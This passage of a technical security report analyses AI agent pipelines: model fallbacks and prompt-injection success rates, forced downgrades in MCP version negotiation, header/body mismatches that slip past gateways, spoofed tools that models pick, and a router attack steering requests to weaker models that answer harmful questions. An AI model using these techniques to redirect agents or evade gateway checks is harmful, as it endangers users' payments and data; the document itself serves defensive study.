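| Computer use, no added safeguards | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Browser use, no added safeguards | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Browser use, with safeguards | 6.5% | 0.5% |

In coding and computer use, the fallback was clearly easier to attack than the newer model. In browser use, the two were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but with safeguards the fallback was much harder to attack. Anthropic then wrote new browser safeguards that cut successful attacks on both models to about zero. Operators therefore can't assume the newer model is safer in every setting, and need to test each combination of model and safeguards.

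These are a vendor's tests of its own products. The automated attackers used for coding and computer use also predate Mythos 5, which may make the newer model look better than it would against a new attack.

A third comparison shows a smaller gap. Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 when a request looks like offensive hacking, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on an indirect prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%.

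### Random and forced fallbacks

Let p be the attack success rate against the primary model, q the rate against the fallback, and f the share of requests that fall back. If fallbacks have nothing to do with the attack, the average success rate is

(1 − f) × p + f × q

With Mellafe Zuvic's two means and a fallback share of 5%, this gives

0.95 × 0.189 + 0.05 × 0.603 ≈ 0.21

That is barely worse than the primary model alone. But if the attacker can force a fallback whenever he attacks, his success rate is 0.603. Both results use group means, not a measured pair, so they only illustrate the difference between a random and a forced fallback.

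The coding results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 without safeguards give an average of about 0.78% for random fallbacks and 7.03% for forced ones. In the random case, the 5% of requests that fall back account for about 45% of the expected successes. The fallback's share of the remaining risk grows as the primary model becomes more robust.

The average also rises if a conversation stays on the fallback after switching. Suppose each request has a 5% chance of causing the switch, and the conversation never switches back. The fallback then answers, on average, about 39% of the first 20 requests. Using the two group means, the average attack success rate rises from 0.21 to about 0.35, even though the attacker does nothing to cause the switch.

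None of these tests measured how reliably an attacker can trigger a fallback, so the figure for a determined attacker could be anywhere between the random and forced cases.

In DROWN, the attacker can contact the old server at any time, so every server that shares the key is only as secure as the weakest one. A fallback model, by contrast, can do harm only when the pipeline sends it a request. Persistent memory makes the two cases more alike. If, during an outage, the fallback saves the stranger's account number as the supplier's, the primary model may act on that note weeks later.

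### Old endpoints and retired settings

An old endpoint resembles DROWN more closely, because an attacker can often call it directly. If the payment provider added the audience check only to its new server, the old one will still accept a token stolen from the expenses system, even if the victim has never used the old server.

MCP is also retiring HTTP+SSE, an earlier way of carrying messages between clients and remote servers that has been deprecated since the March 2025 revision. The July 2026 revision placed it under a formal policy that guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, and Model Context Protocol promises a "year-long offramp". HTTP+SSE will therefore remain in the standard until about mid-2027, more than two years after it was deprecated. Servers that use it can keep running even after it is removed from the specification.

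When a company supports both transports, trouble is more likely to come from protecting one less well than from a security flaw in HTTP+SSE itself. Deprecation doesn't imply such a flaw, and the release notes don't give one as the reason. For example, requests over the newer transport must now name the method and tool in their headers, so that a gateway can authorize a call without parsing its contents. This requirement doesn't apply to HTTP+SSE, so a gateway that relies on these headers needs another rule for the old transport or has to refuse it.

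Operators may also be wrong about what they have switched off. Aviram and colleagues found that OpenSSL let a client choose an encryption method that the server's configuration had disabled, so an unusual client could still use SSLv2 on some servers where it appeared to be off. Duo recommended trying to connect as the easiest check for services such as mail servers. The team should test an old payment endpoint the same way, by calling it with a valid token even if the configuration file lists it as closed.

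Agents can also keep outdated settings. A developer who set up Anthropic's fallback in June 2026 could name only Opus 4.8. Anthropic now recommends Opus 5 for biology requests to Fable 5, but the old list stays in force until someone edits it. With the automatic setting, nobody has to maintain a list, but the fallback may change to a model that the developer's company has never tested. For an agent that makes payments, a fixed list seems safer if someone is responsible for reviewing it. Fable 5 is already marked as a legacy model, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists June 2027 as the model's earliest retirement date.

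### The case for compatibility

Operators have good reasons to keep fallbacks and old endpoints. If the invoice assistant has only one model, an outage stops all its work. Classifiers also block legitimate requests, and a fallback often lets those users continue. A customer that still depends on the old payment endpoint may need months to change its software. The stated reason for Model Context Protocol's twelve-month window is to give people time to plan upgrades instead of reacting to them.

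This argument is strongest for mail servers. If two servers can't agree on encryption, they usually send the mail unencrypted. Many administrators therefore enabled every method they could, assuming that bad encryption was better than none, and 28% of mail servers on port 25 supported SSLv2. This was sensible for mail, but using the same key for a website was a mistake, because the mail server's SSLv2 support then exposed web traffic that had been secure.

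Aviram and colleagues argue that waiting for a practical attack before giving up compatibility works badly for cryptography, where the first sign of a weakness can appear long before anyone can exploit it, though they accept that software makers are right to value compatibility. DROWN adapted an 18-year-old attack. After DROWN was discovered, OpenSSL's developers changed the software so that no server setting could leave it vulnerable.

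Keeping an old component for compatibility is much less risky when it shares no authority with the new one. The provider could keep the old payment endpoint for its one remaining customer, but have it accept only tokens issued for that endpoint and allow payments only from that customer's account. During an outage, the fallback model could still read invoices and match them to orders, while payments waited until the main model came back or a person approved them.

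## Honest negotiation: versions, tool descriptions and model routers

Letting a router choose between the models breaks the fourth assumption, that negotiation is honest. In a negotiation, two parties that each support several options settle on one. An attacker who controls this step can make them settle on a weaker option, so he doesn't have to break the strong one. This is called a downgrade attack, and web browsers were open to a very simple one until 2014.

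### Forced retries

TLS had long since replaced SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996, but most browsers and many servers still supported the old version. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a client offered a version they didn't recognise, so browsers reacted to a failed connection by trying again with an older one. In October 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google published POODLE, which exploits these retries:

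1. The victim's browser offers a modern version of TLS. An attacker on the network blocks the handshake.
2. The browser assumes that the server is faulty and retries with older versions. The attacker blocks each attempt until the browser offers SSL 3.0.
3. A script on a page that the attacker controls makes the browser send many requests to the target site, each with the victim's login cookie.
4. SSL 3.0 doesn't check the contents of the padding that fills up the last encrypted block. The attacker replaces this block with a copy of one that contains part of the cookie. The server accepts about one altered request in 256, and each acceptance reveals one byte.

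The check value at the end of each TLS handshake would have exposed an attacker who altered the browser's list of versions, but POODLE altered nothing in the handshake. On the last attempt, the browser itself offered only SSL 3.0 and the server accepted it, so their records of the handshake matched.

Two attacks from 2015 did alter the messages. In FREAK, the attacker changed the client's request so that the server sent a weak RSA key left over from old export rules, and faulty clients accepted it although they hadn't requested one. In Logjam, the attacker changed the request so that the server sent weak Diffie-Hellman parameters, which even correct clients accepted because the server's signature didn't cover the choice of method. The final check value didn't stop either attack because the attacker could break the weak keys and compute the value.

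### Signing the whole exchange

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has the server sign a hash of all the handshake messages so far, including the client's original offer. An attacker who removes the strong options from that offer now has to forge a signature made with the server's long-term key, and weak session keys don't make that easier. Both sides then exchange check values computed over the handshake, so each can detect any difference between their records.

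A forced retry needs another defence, because the client's and server's records of the final attempt agree. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 is asked for an older version, it puts a fixed marker in the random number it sends. A client that also supports TLS 1.3 ends the handshake when it sees the marker, because the two should have agreed on TLS 1.3. In most older handshakes the server's signature covers the random number, so the attacker can't remove the marker. The exception is the kind of RSA handshake that DROWN exploited.

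### How MCP settles on a version

MCP no longer has an opening handshake to sign. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility*, the server instead checks the version named in each request and accepts or rejects each request independently. A server that doesn't support the version returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client picks one and tries again. A client can also ask in advance by calling `server/discover`, which every server must support but no client has to use.

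Older servers expect `initialize`, the handshake that the July 2026 revision removed. A client that supports both protocols tries the new one first. If it gets an error that only a modern server would send, it corrects the request and stays with the new protocol. Over HTTP, if the server rejects the request without such an error, the client treats the server as old and falls back to `initialize`, then possibly to HTTP+SSE.

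Developers rarely write this logic themselves, so the settings of the official development kits matter a great deal. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* describes three modes for TypeScript, and its Python page of the same title describes similar ones.

| Mode | TypeScript kit | Python kit |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Uses `initialize` without asking first (the default) | Uses `initialize` without asking first |
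| Auto | Sends `server/discover` and falls back if the server seems old | Does the same (the default) |
| Pinned | Sends `server/discover` and refuses to connect if the server lacks the pinned version | Sends nothing in advance and doesn't check |

In November 2026 the TypeScript kit still used the old handshake by default. A company can therefore upgrade both its client and its server and still run the old protocol between them, without an attacker forcing the downgrade or an error message revealing it. Python clients switch to the new protocol as soon as the server supports it.

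Pinning prevents fallback in both kits, but the Python kit relies on the developer to know what the server supports. According to the compatibility rules, an old server might even process a modern request under the old rules.

### Who could force the old handshake

Connections to remote MCP servers normally run over TLS, so an attacker on the network can't read or rewrite the reply to `server/discover`, but might still be able to trigger a fallback in other ways. The following analysis is based on the documentation, not on a demonstrated attack.

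Dropping packets was enough for POODLE but mostly fails here. In auto mode over HTTP, the TypeScript kit treats silence as an outage and refuses to connect. It also doesn't treat a login demand or a server crash as a sign of an old server. Clients in a browser are an exception. Browsers hide the reason when a request to another site fails, and many older servers reject the new headers in a way that causes this kind of failure, so the kit falls back. If an attacker cuts the connection, the failure might look the same to the client.

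Software that handles the decrypted traffic, such as the gateways many companies use, has more influence. If a gateway answers the probe with a 400 error and an empty page, the client treats the server as old. A firewall that rejects unfamiliar headers could cause this by accident. When the client runs the server as a program on the same machine, it also treats a missing reply as a sign that the server is old, so anything that delays the reply for long enough forces a fallback.

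Clients may also store and reuse a record of which protocol a server supports. The TypeScript documentation warns that an outdated record "succeeds silently" after the server has been upgraded. Anyone who can edit that record can keep the client on the old protocol without touching the connection. Neither kit's documentation describes a marker like TLS 1.3's, which would let a server that supports both protocols signal that the client is using the older one.

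The user would lose much less than in POODLE, because the older MCP versions don't weaken the encryption. Some newer protections also remain. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that the TypeScript kit's new authorization checks, including issuer validation, apply under both protocols once a developer has turned them on. But a fallback brings back protocol sessions, lets the server send the client unprompted questions, and removes the requirement that a request's headers match its body.

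An attacker with a stolen token can write his own client and start with `initialize`, without having to trick anyone else's client into falling back. The TypeScript kit's standard HTTP handler serves old clients by default, so he gets the old rules even if every legitimate client has pinned the new version. To prevent this, the operator has to set the handler to reject old clients.

### Two copies of a tool's name

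The new headers, which gateways read, only repeat what is in the message body. An MCP tool call over HTTP therefore contains the tool's name twice, and the server acts on the copy in the body. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists these headers among the "minor changes" of the July revision, and the Agentic AI Foundation promotes them as a way to set policy.

Suppose the company's gateway allows the invoice assistant to read invoices but not to pay them. An attacker with the assistant's token sends a request that names the invoice reader in the header and the payment tool in the body. The gateway checks the header and lets the request through. If the server looks only at the body and the token's scope covers payments, the server pays the invoice.

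Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires the server to compare the two and reject any request where they differ. The same rule covers the protocol version and any argument that the server's developer chooses to copy into a header, such as a customer number. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal introducing the rule, a caller could use a mismatch to have a request routed to a less secure region, or to avoid a rate limit by giving another customer's number. *The New MCP Specification*, a post by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the network company Akamai, also lists such mismatches among the revision's new risks, but doesn't demonstrate an attack.

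Only servers that follow the July revision must compare the headers with the body. An attacker can declare an older version, and a server that supports both versions may then act on the body without checking it against the headers. The specification advises gateways that rely on the headers to reject requests that declare an older version or none. But doing so also blocks every TypeScript client that still has the default setting, so gateway operators have a strong reason not to follow the advice.

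Matching copies can also both be wrong. If the stranger's email leads the model to pay the wrong account, the client puts that account number in both places. The proposal forbids gateways and servers from trusting copied arguments in security decisions because a model or a malicious client may have set their values.

### Descriptions written by the seller

The assistant's model chooses which tool to call using the name, plain-language description and argument schema that each server supplies for its own tools. These are offers, much like the options a TLS server accepts. Signing them would prove that the client received the server's offer unaltered, but the offer could still be false.

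TLS also limits what a server can gain by misstating its abilities, because the handshake fails if the server claims to support an encryption method it lacks. In an agent pipeline, however, a tool that falsely claims to be the bank's approved payment service can accept the call and return a convincing receipt.

The reply to `server/discover` has the same weakness. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* warns that nobody verifies the server's name and that clients shouldn't rely on it for security. The reply can also include instructions for the model on how to use the server. If a host adds these to the context window, an unverified server can directly influence the model's choice.

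A2A's agent cards are also offers. A signature would show who published the bookkeeping agent's card, but not whether the agent can match invoices to orders or what else it does with those records.

An honest offer can also change after a user has approved it. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) describes "rug pulls", in which a tool behaves well until people depend on it and then turns harmful. A host can store a fingerprint of each approved description and schema, and ask the user to approve the tool again if either changes.

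The client has to compare fingerprints every time it fetches the list of tools, including in the middle of a task. If a server rejects a call because the copied headers don't fit the tool's schema, the client is supposed to fetch the list again and retry. A malicious server could replace a definition then. A fingerprint can't detect new code behind an unchanged description.

### Two tools with one name

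MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name. In February 2026, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues tested this by connecting a client to a genuine payment server and an attacker's server, both of which offered a payment tool with the same name. The attacker controlled only his own server. They counted a trial as a violation if the client sent the payment request to the attacker while the genuine server was available.

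The team ran 100 trials in each condition. When the client took the first matching tool, there were 0 violations if the genuine server came first and 100 if the attacker's did. The results were the same when file names in a registry set the order. When the client instead scored each tool's description against the task, there were 0 violations if the genuine tool's description contained signs of trustworthiness and 100 if the attacker's did. When the attacker copied the genuine description and the client broke ties at random, there were 52 violations.

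No language model took part in the choice, so most of these numbers follow from the rules the team programmed, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment shows that nothing in MCP prevented the wrong choice, but it can't show how often a real agent would make it.

In a November follow-up, *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested that with five models. They gave each model one genuine tool for fetching a dataset and one attacker's tool. They varied the name, description and arguments of the attacker's tool, and ran ten prompts five times each for every combination. The table shows how often the models chose the attacker's tool.

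| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, compatible arguments | 12% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| Same name and description, compatible arguments | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, compatible arguments, claims of official approval | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

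A shared name did little by itself, but the attack became effective when the tool could also accept the arguments the task required. A rule against duplicate names wouldn't stop the tool in the last row, which has its own name and merely claims to be officially approved.

Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification in the other 94% of trials in the fourth row. Asking is much safer than choosing the attacker's tool, but an unattended assistant may have nobody to ask, and a user who sees two tools with the same name and description may not know which to pick.

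The 100% rates are odd because, with the name and description copied, the text gave the models little reason to prefer the attacker's tool, and guessing would have picked it only about half the time. Something else, perhaps the order of the list, probably determined the choice. If it was the order, a different arrangement might have favoured the genuine tool just as consistently. Half of the prompts stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, yet three of the models still chose the attacker's tool every time.

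The exact wording also mattered. In the combination shown in the last row, GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's tool 4% of the time in the main experiment, but about 25% of the time on average when the team tried five different names. The study covers only one harmless task, so its rates are weak evidence about payments.

Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that each tool needs an identity tied to a verified provider, for example through signed descriptions that the client checks. The host already has part of this information because it tracks which connection each tool came from. For a remote server, TLS has also verified the domain name. The host can therefore allow payment calls only to the payment provider's address, regardless of any tool's description. Someone has to enter that address beforehand, and it must not come from information the server supplies about itself.

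### Routers that read the prompt

A model router chooses which model answers a request, usually to save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model. Many routers base this choice on the prompt's text, so anyone who writes part of the prompt can influence it.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues tested such routers in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025). They generated short pieces of text that could be added to almost any question to make the router send it to the more expensive model. The attack worked on several open-source routers, with and without access to their internals, and on commercial routing services. The additions didn't make the answers noticeably worse. The team could also generate additions that passed an obvious defence, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability.

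This attack mainly costs the operator money, since the request ends up with a stronger model. A downgrade attack sends the request to a weaker one. The security company Adversa AI reported such an attack, which it named PROMISQROUTE, in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which in ChatGPT was a group of models behind a router. Adversa found that phrases asking for a quick or simple response could steer a request to a weaker model, which then answered harmful questions that the main model would have refused. Adversa gave examples rather than a measured success rate, and as an outside company it had to infer which model had answered.

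OpenAI designed the router to respond to the user's wording, and its launch announcement gave "think hard about this" as an example. A request for a quick answer is therefore a legitimate signal when it comes from the user, but in an agent pipeline the same request can come from the stranger's email. Developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API chose the model themselves, so this router wouldn't have affected an invoice assistant built that way. A router that the company added itself could affect it.

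Signing the negotiation wouldn't help, because the router receives exactly the prompt the host sent. The host could instead choose the model before it opens any mail, using information the stranger can't write, such as the type of task and who requested it. This makes the router less useful, since it can no longer tell a simple invoice from a complicated one.

One compromise would be to let the router pick the model that reads invoices but keep a fixed model for payments. The payment model would then have to treat the first model's summaries as untrusted, because the stranger may have influenced both which model was chosen and what it wrote.

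## What model checking of combined agent protocols found

The invoice assistant's host combines two protocols, MCP for its tools and A2A for the bookkeeping agent. Testers can try a few paths by hand, but a failure may occur only when several ordinary events happen in an unusual order. Two 2026 papers used a model checker to search for such orders systematically. Zheng and Zhang published the first, AgentRFC, in March. In June, they and three colleagues published a larger study built around a framework called AgentThread.

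### States, actions and a broken invariant

A model checker works on a simplified description of a system. A state records everything the description tracks at one moment, such as which agent holds which permission. An action changes the state, and may be possible only when a certain condition holds. An invariant is a statement that should be true in every state the system can reach.

The checker starts from the initial state and tries every possible action, then every action from each resulting state, and so on. If it reaches a state that breaks the invariant, it outputs a counterexample, which is the shortest sequence of actions that leads there.

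Both papers use a language called TLA+ for their descriptions and a program called TLC to check them. The number of states grows very quickly, so TLC needs limits on quantities such as the number of agents and messages. *TraceFix* (2026), which presents a system for repairing agents' coordination rules, explains that TLC checks every order of events within those limits rather than a sample.

In AgentRFC, the invariant for delegation is

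delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A], for any two different agents A and B

An agent must delegate only capabilities it originally had. TLC found a short trace that violates this invariant in A2A. One agent delegates a capability to a second agent, which an attacker controls, and the second agent passes on more than it received. For example, the assistant lets the bookkeeping agent read invoices, and the bookkeeping agent then gives a third agent permission to read and pay them. A2A sets no limit on the scope of a delegation, so no condition in the model blocks the second delegation.

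If "original" in the invariant means only what an agent held at the start, the bookkeeping agent can't pass on its permission to read invoices, because it received that permission later. The invariant would then count a harmless delegation as a failure. It would also miss a harmful one, because the assistant, if it can make payments, could delegate payment even when the user has asked it only to read.

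*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead compares each step with the previous one, requiring Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ is the set of capabilities delegated at step i. This is essentially Gallo's chain. The requirement allows the harmless delegation, and it blocks the harmful one if the first set contains only what the task needs.

Neither version controls what an agent does with access it legitimately has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor can't prevent a leak to an authorized destination that is visible from outside if it checks only capabilities and ignores the content and quantity of the data.

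### From specification text to a replayed test

AgentThread turns a written specification into tests in six steps:

1. The researchers collect the specification, schemas, examples and software for a protocol.
2. With machine help, they extract every clause that affects behaviour or safety. They record who must follow it and whether it is mandatory ("MUST"), recommended ("SHOULD") or optional ("MAY"). MCP yielded 37 clauses.
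3. They convert the clauses into structured records of what each party can do, when, and with what effect. Automatic checks reject a record if its source text doesn't exist.
4. A compiler translates the records into TLA+. If a clause has two possible readings, the model includes both.
5. TLC checks each invariant in a separate run, because it would otherwise stop at the first failure.
6. An adapter, written by hand for each protocol, replays the counterexample against the official development kit. If the trace can't run, the researchers look in the source code for the missing protection.

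The model labels each action as something the protocol allows, an accident such as an expired token, or a move by the attacker, so a reader can see whether a failure requires an attacker. One MCP failure did not require one. A session opened and closed normally, but its credential stayed valid even after the session closed.

To combine two protocols, Zheng and colleagues put both sets of actions into one model and add a bridge, the software that carries text or authority from one protocol to the other. In the invoice assistant, the host is the bridge. Each bridge has a fixed list of rights, and the model allows a bridge action only if the list includes the right that action needs. For example, Snyk's attack with the web page requires a host that can read files and use the network. A counterexample also shows which right made the failure possible.

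The model checking then covers two kinds of obligation. Boundary-risk obligations concern attack paths across the bridge, such as outside text leading to a file read. Preservation obligations require that the bridge not break its own rules, for instance by inventing a login or hiding a record of a delegation.

### Thirty counterexamples

The study covers MCP, A2A and three other protocols. ANP, the Agent Network Protocol, has built-in identity checks and encryption. ACP-Cap, the Agent Communication Protocol, is a general standard for exchanges between agents. ACP-Client connects code editors to coding agents.

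Zheng and colleagues applied eleven checks to each of the five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, the specification failed in 35 and passed in 10, and the other 10 did not apply or went unchecked. All five protocols failed the checks on credential handling, consent, audit records and safe behaviour after an error.

According to the matrix, tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 failures. This count may be too low. The matrix lists every ACP-Client failure and ANP's consent and audit failures as found only in the specification, but the paper's summary of the software tests lists seven of those cells as failures in both the specification and the software. Including these seven would raise the count to 19.

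Of the 80 implementation tests, 64 were on development kits, seven on official MCP reference servers and nine on combinations. Some ran the software, while others only confirmed from its source code that a protection was absent. The reference server that fetches web pages forwarded all five kinds of injected text the team tried. This shows that hostile text can reach a model, but not that the model will obey it.

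The table shows the results for the eight combined models.

| Combination | Obligations | Counterexamples | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and ACP-Client | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| A2A and ACP-Cap | 5 | 3 | None |
| MCP and ACP-Cap | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | None |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | None |
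| Total | 43 | 30 | 9 |

The MCP and A2A counterexample fits the invoice assistant closely:

1. An MCP tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction, such as the stranger's email, and nothing sanitizes it.
2. The bridge takes this text into the context it uses to coordinate other agents. The model now marks the bridge as tainted.
3. The tainted bridge causes a delegation that gives the receiving agent more authority than its original grant.
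4. The audit trail is incomplete, because the bridge lies outside the logs of both protocols.

This trace combines unsanitized text from MCP with unlimited delegation from A2A. A model of either protocol alone could not produce it, because the MCP model has no delegation and the A2A model has no tool output.

The failures in the other combinations fall into three groups. Some come from intermediaries that the endpoints can't see. If the payment server passes calls on to a second MCP server, the assistant ends up trusting that server too, with no way to check it.

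Other failures arise because two protocols handle consent or authority differently. A host could take an action that needs approval under one protocol and send it through another that doesn't require it, so the user would see no prompt. AgentRFC calls this a confused deputy.

The two ANP combinations produced the third group. ANP can verify who sent a message, but a verified sender can still pass on a hostile instruction or delegate too much.

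### The unowned bridge

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each of 35 security controls in four protocols, and whether the development kit enforces it. They left out ACP-Cap because its developers have archived it. ANP's identity check was the only security-relevant control with both an owner and enforcement. A few others also had both, but they governed only message formats and the stages of a session.

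The records contain 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification assigns a responsibility, but the kit has no mechanism for carrying it out. No protocol assigns responsibility for the bridge, whether it connects two MCP servers, coordinates A2A agents or gives a coding agent MCP tools.

This result is for development kits, and finished products probably have more protection. Cursor, for example, asks users to approve tool calls regardless of what the kit does. But each product's developers decide what to ask and when, so a user who moves the same servers to another host may lose that protection.

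A flaw that nobody owns is also harder to report. When a second group found gaps in A2A itself, it could send the two worst to the protocol's maintainers, who are now working on them. But no single maintainer is responsible for a flaw in the path from MCP through a host to A2A, and each can reasonably reply that their own part works as designed.

### How much the counts can support

Zheng and colleagues found that 30 of 43 obligations failed, but they warn against reading this as an estimate of the share of agent systems that are insecure. They chose the obligations themselves, and the failure rate depends heavily on that choice. Of the 43, 31 are boundary-risk obligations and 12 are preservation obligations. If all 12 preservation obligations passed, which seems likely for rules about a bridge's own correct behaviour, then 30 of the 31 boundary-risk obligations failed. The team also ran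 40 checks that the models were well formed, and all of them passed. Including these checks would lower the failure rate from 70% to 36% with no change in the agents' safety.

AgentRFC reported that 20 of 21 combined invariants failed, a rate of 95%, compared with 70% in the study three months later. The lower rate isn't evidence of progress, because the later study used more combinations and different obligations. The two papers may also have analysed different documents, since AgentRFC describes ANP as a vague white paper called the Agent Negotiation Protocol and rates it the least mature of the group.

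Checking a small model can prove that a failure is possible in that model. AgentThread's models have at most four agents and eight messages, and each run stops after 12 operations. An attack that needs only one tool on each of two servers fits easily within these limits. But the 13 obligations that passed could still fail in a larger system or a longer run.

The models also combine only two protocols at a time, because a third would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which bridge action caused a failure. The invoice assistant has two MCP servers and an A2A agent, so a failure that occurs only when all three interact would not appear in any of these models.

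Only two of the eight combinations had any software tests, and four of the nine tests just inspected source code. The tests did not cover the MCP and A2A trace. TLC found that trace because the model allows a tainted bridge to delegate too much. The trace does not show whether a real language model would do so, or how often.

Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, ran live models between the same two protocols. In each of 480 trials, a model read an invented customer record over MCP and then chose whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent. The record had no label, a confidential label or a label marking it as fine to share. The table shows the number of trials, out of 40 per condition, in which the model sent a message containing at least one field copied from the record.

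| Model | Confidential | No label | Fine to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing a record marked as public is not necessarily a mistake, but the label was just a line of text in the record, so anyone who can write that line may be able to influence what leaves the company. The same bridge gave very different results with different language models, and a TLA+ description that contains no language model cannot capture that variation.

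In an earlier experiment, text from a remote agent claimed that someone had already approved an action. In 319 trials, none of the models requested a tool that would change anything. They didn't do so in the harmless control trials either, so Mahapatra does not count this as resistance. Neither experiment gave a model the chance to delegate more authority than it had received, so the decisive step of the MCP and A2A trace remains untested.

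### A second group's analysis of A2A

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the A2A half of that trace. It analysed version 1.0.0 of the protocol independently of AgentThread. It assumed that every party follows all mandatory and recommended rules and turns on every optional protection, so any remaining gap can't be the fault of a careless developer.

They found eleven such gaps, one of which concerns delegation over several hops. A user asks agent A for something, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. If C needs a credential, its request travels back along the chain without any record of who made it. The user sees only a request from A, and an attacker who controls B can keep the credential the user provides. TLC found a counterexample to the team's invariant for this case, and found none after the team added a verifiable record of the chain to the model.

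Zheng and colleagues' work also shows why machine-assisted analysis needs human review. The automated steps accepted 15 distinct candidates, but the researchers rejected four because an existing rule prevented the attack. They also have a category for errors that their own model introduced, but they don't report how many they found.

The two studies disagree on one point, capability attestation. AgentThread's matrix gives A2A a pass, while Lotfi and colleagues list unattested skills among their eleven gaps. The studies probably checked different properties. AgentRFC defines attestation as a cryptographic link between a list of capabilities and the agent that published it. A signed agent card provides that link but doesn't prove that the agent has the skills it lists. A pass in the matrix means only that the protocol satisfied the invariant as written.

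Lotfi and colleagues leave the combination of A2A and MCP to future work, so nobody outside the original group has yet checked the results for the combined protocols.

### Broken rules and missing features

Most of the 35 specification failures break no mandatory rule in the specification, so Zheng and colleagues don't classify them as non-conformance. For example, A2A fails one of their checks because it allows unlimited delegation, but its specification doesn't require a limit, so a developer who reports this to A2A's maintainers is requesting a new feature.

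The study's main example of non-conformance is that the official development kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) passes tool outputs on unchanged, although the protocol requires them to be sanitized. But the 2025-11-25 specification, which the study used, places that duty on servers, and the kit is a library for building servers. A developer could use the kit and still sanitize the output in their own code. The tests on the three reference servers are better evidence, because the duty applies to those servers and they also let the injected text through.

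### After the July 2026 revision

The 28 July revision of MCP removed some of what the study had checked, but it left other parts unchanged in its rules for tools, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

| Failure in MCP | After the revision |
|---|---|
| Closing a session does not revoke its credential | There is no protocol session to close |
| The rules for a session's stages have gaps | MCP no longer has these stages |
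| Injected text can reach the model through a tool result | Unchanged: servers must sanitize, clients should validate |
| The user's consent is not mandatory | Unchanged: clients should ask before sensitive operations |
| Audit records are not mandatory | Unchanged: clients should log tool use |
| Nothing proves who wrote a tool's description | The listed fields of a tool definition still include no signature |

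The first row could mislead anyone who reruns the old checks. The invariant requires that if a session has closed, its credential has been revoked. In a model without sessions, no session ever closes, so the invariant is always true and TLC would report a pass. But a token can outlive the task the assistant needed it for. A useful new invariant would have to refer to the end of the task or to the token's expiry.

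Another formal analysis has the same problem. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) used Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, to reproduce two ways of hijacking an MCP session. It traced both to a server that accepts a session's messages without first checking authorization. That finding still applies to servers that support the older protocol, but analyzing the new one would require modeling the handles that servers now issue.

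The replay tests need work as well. AgentRFC's adapter for MCP includes the `initialize` call, which the revision removed.

The combined results probably change less. The MCP and A2A model tracks an MCP session, but the attack depends on a tool's output reaching the bridge, which can still happen. MCP added conventions for attaching a trace identifier to each request. If the host passed the same identifier to the bookkeeping agent, an investigator could match the records on both sides of the bridge. The listed changes don't require the host to do this, or make anyone responsible for text that leaves MCP for another protocol.

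## Conditions for safe composition and their counterparts in agent systems

Finding failures with a model checker requires a new model for each combination of protocols. Cryptographers also have theorems that give conditions under which a protocol stays secure when it runs alongside other protocols, including ones that don't exist yet.

### When protocols compose

Guttman and Thayer's *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption* (2000) calls the protocol under study the primary and everything else that uses the same keys the secondary. It assumes that their encryption is disjoint, meaning that the secondary never produces an encrypted message the primary would accept and never opens an encrypted message from the primary. It concludes that if the primary achieves its security goals alone, it also achieves them with the secondary running.

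The proof covers any execution in which both protocols run and an attacker interferes. For each path by which something from the secondary reaches the primary, it shows that the attacker did not need it. An attack on the combination would therefore also be an attack on the primary alone. In the earlier example of two sound protocols with one key, P opens {s}pub(S), which came from Q, so the premise fails and the theorem does not protect Q.

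Cortier and Delaune's theorem gives designers a way to meet such a premise. Each protocol puts a different tag, such as its name, inside everything it encrypts, and accepts only messages with its own tag. Neither protocol may send a shared long-term key as part of a message. Under these conditions, if P keeps a secret when it runs alone, it also keeps that secret when it runs beside Q, even if Q is not otherwise secure.

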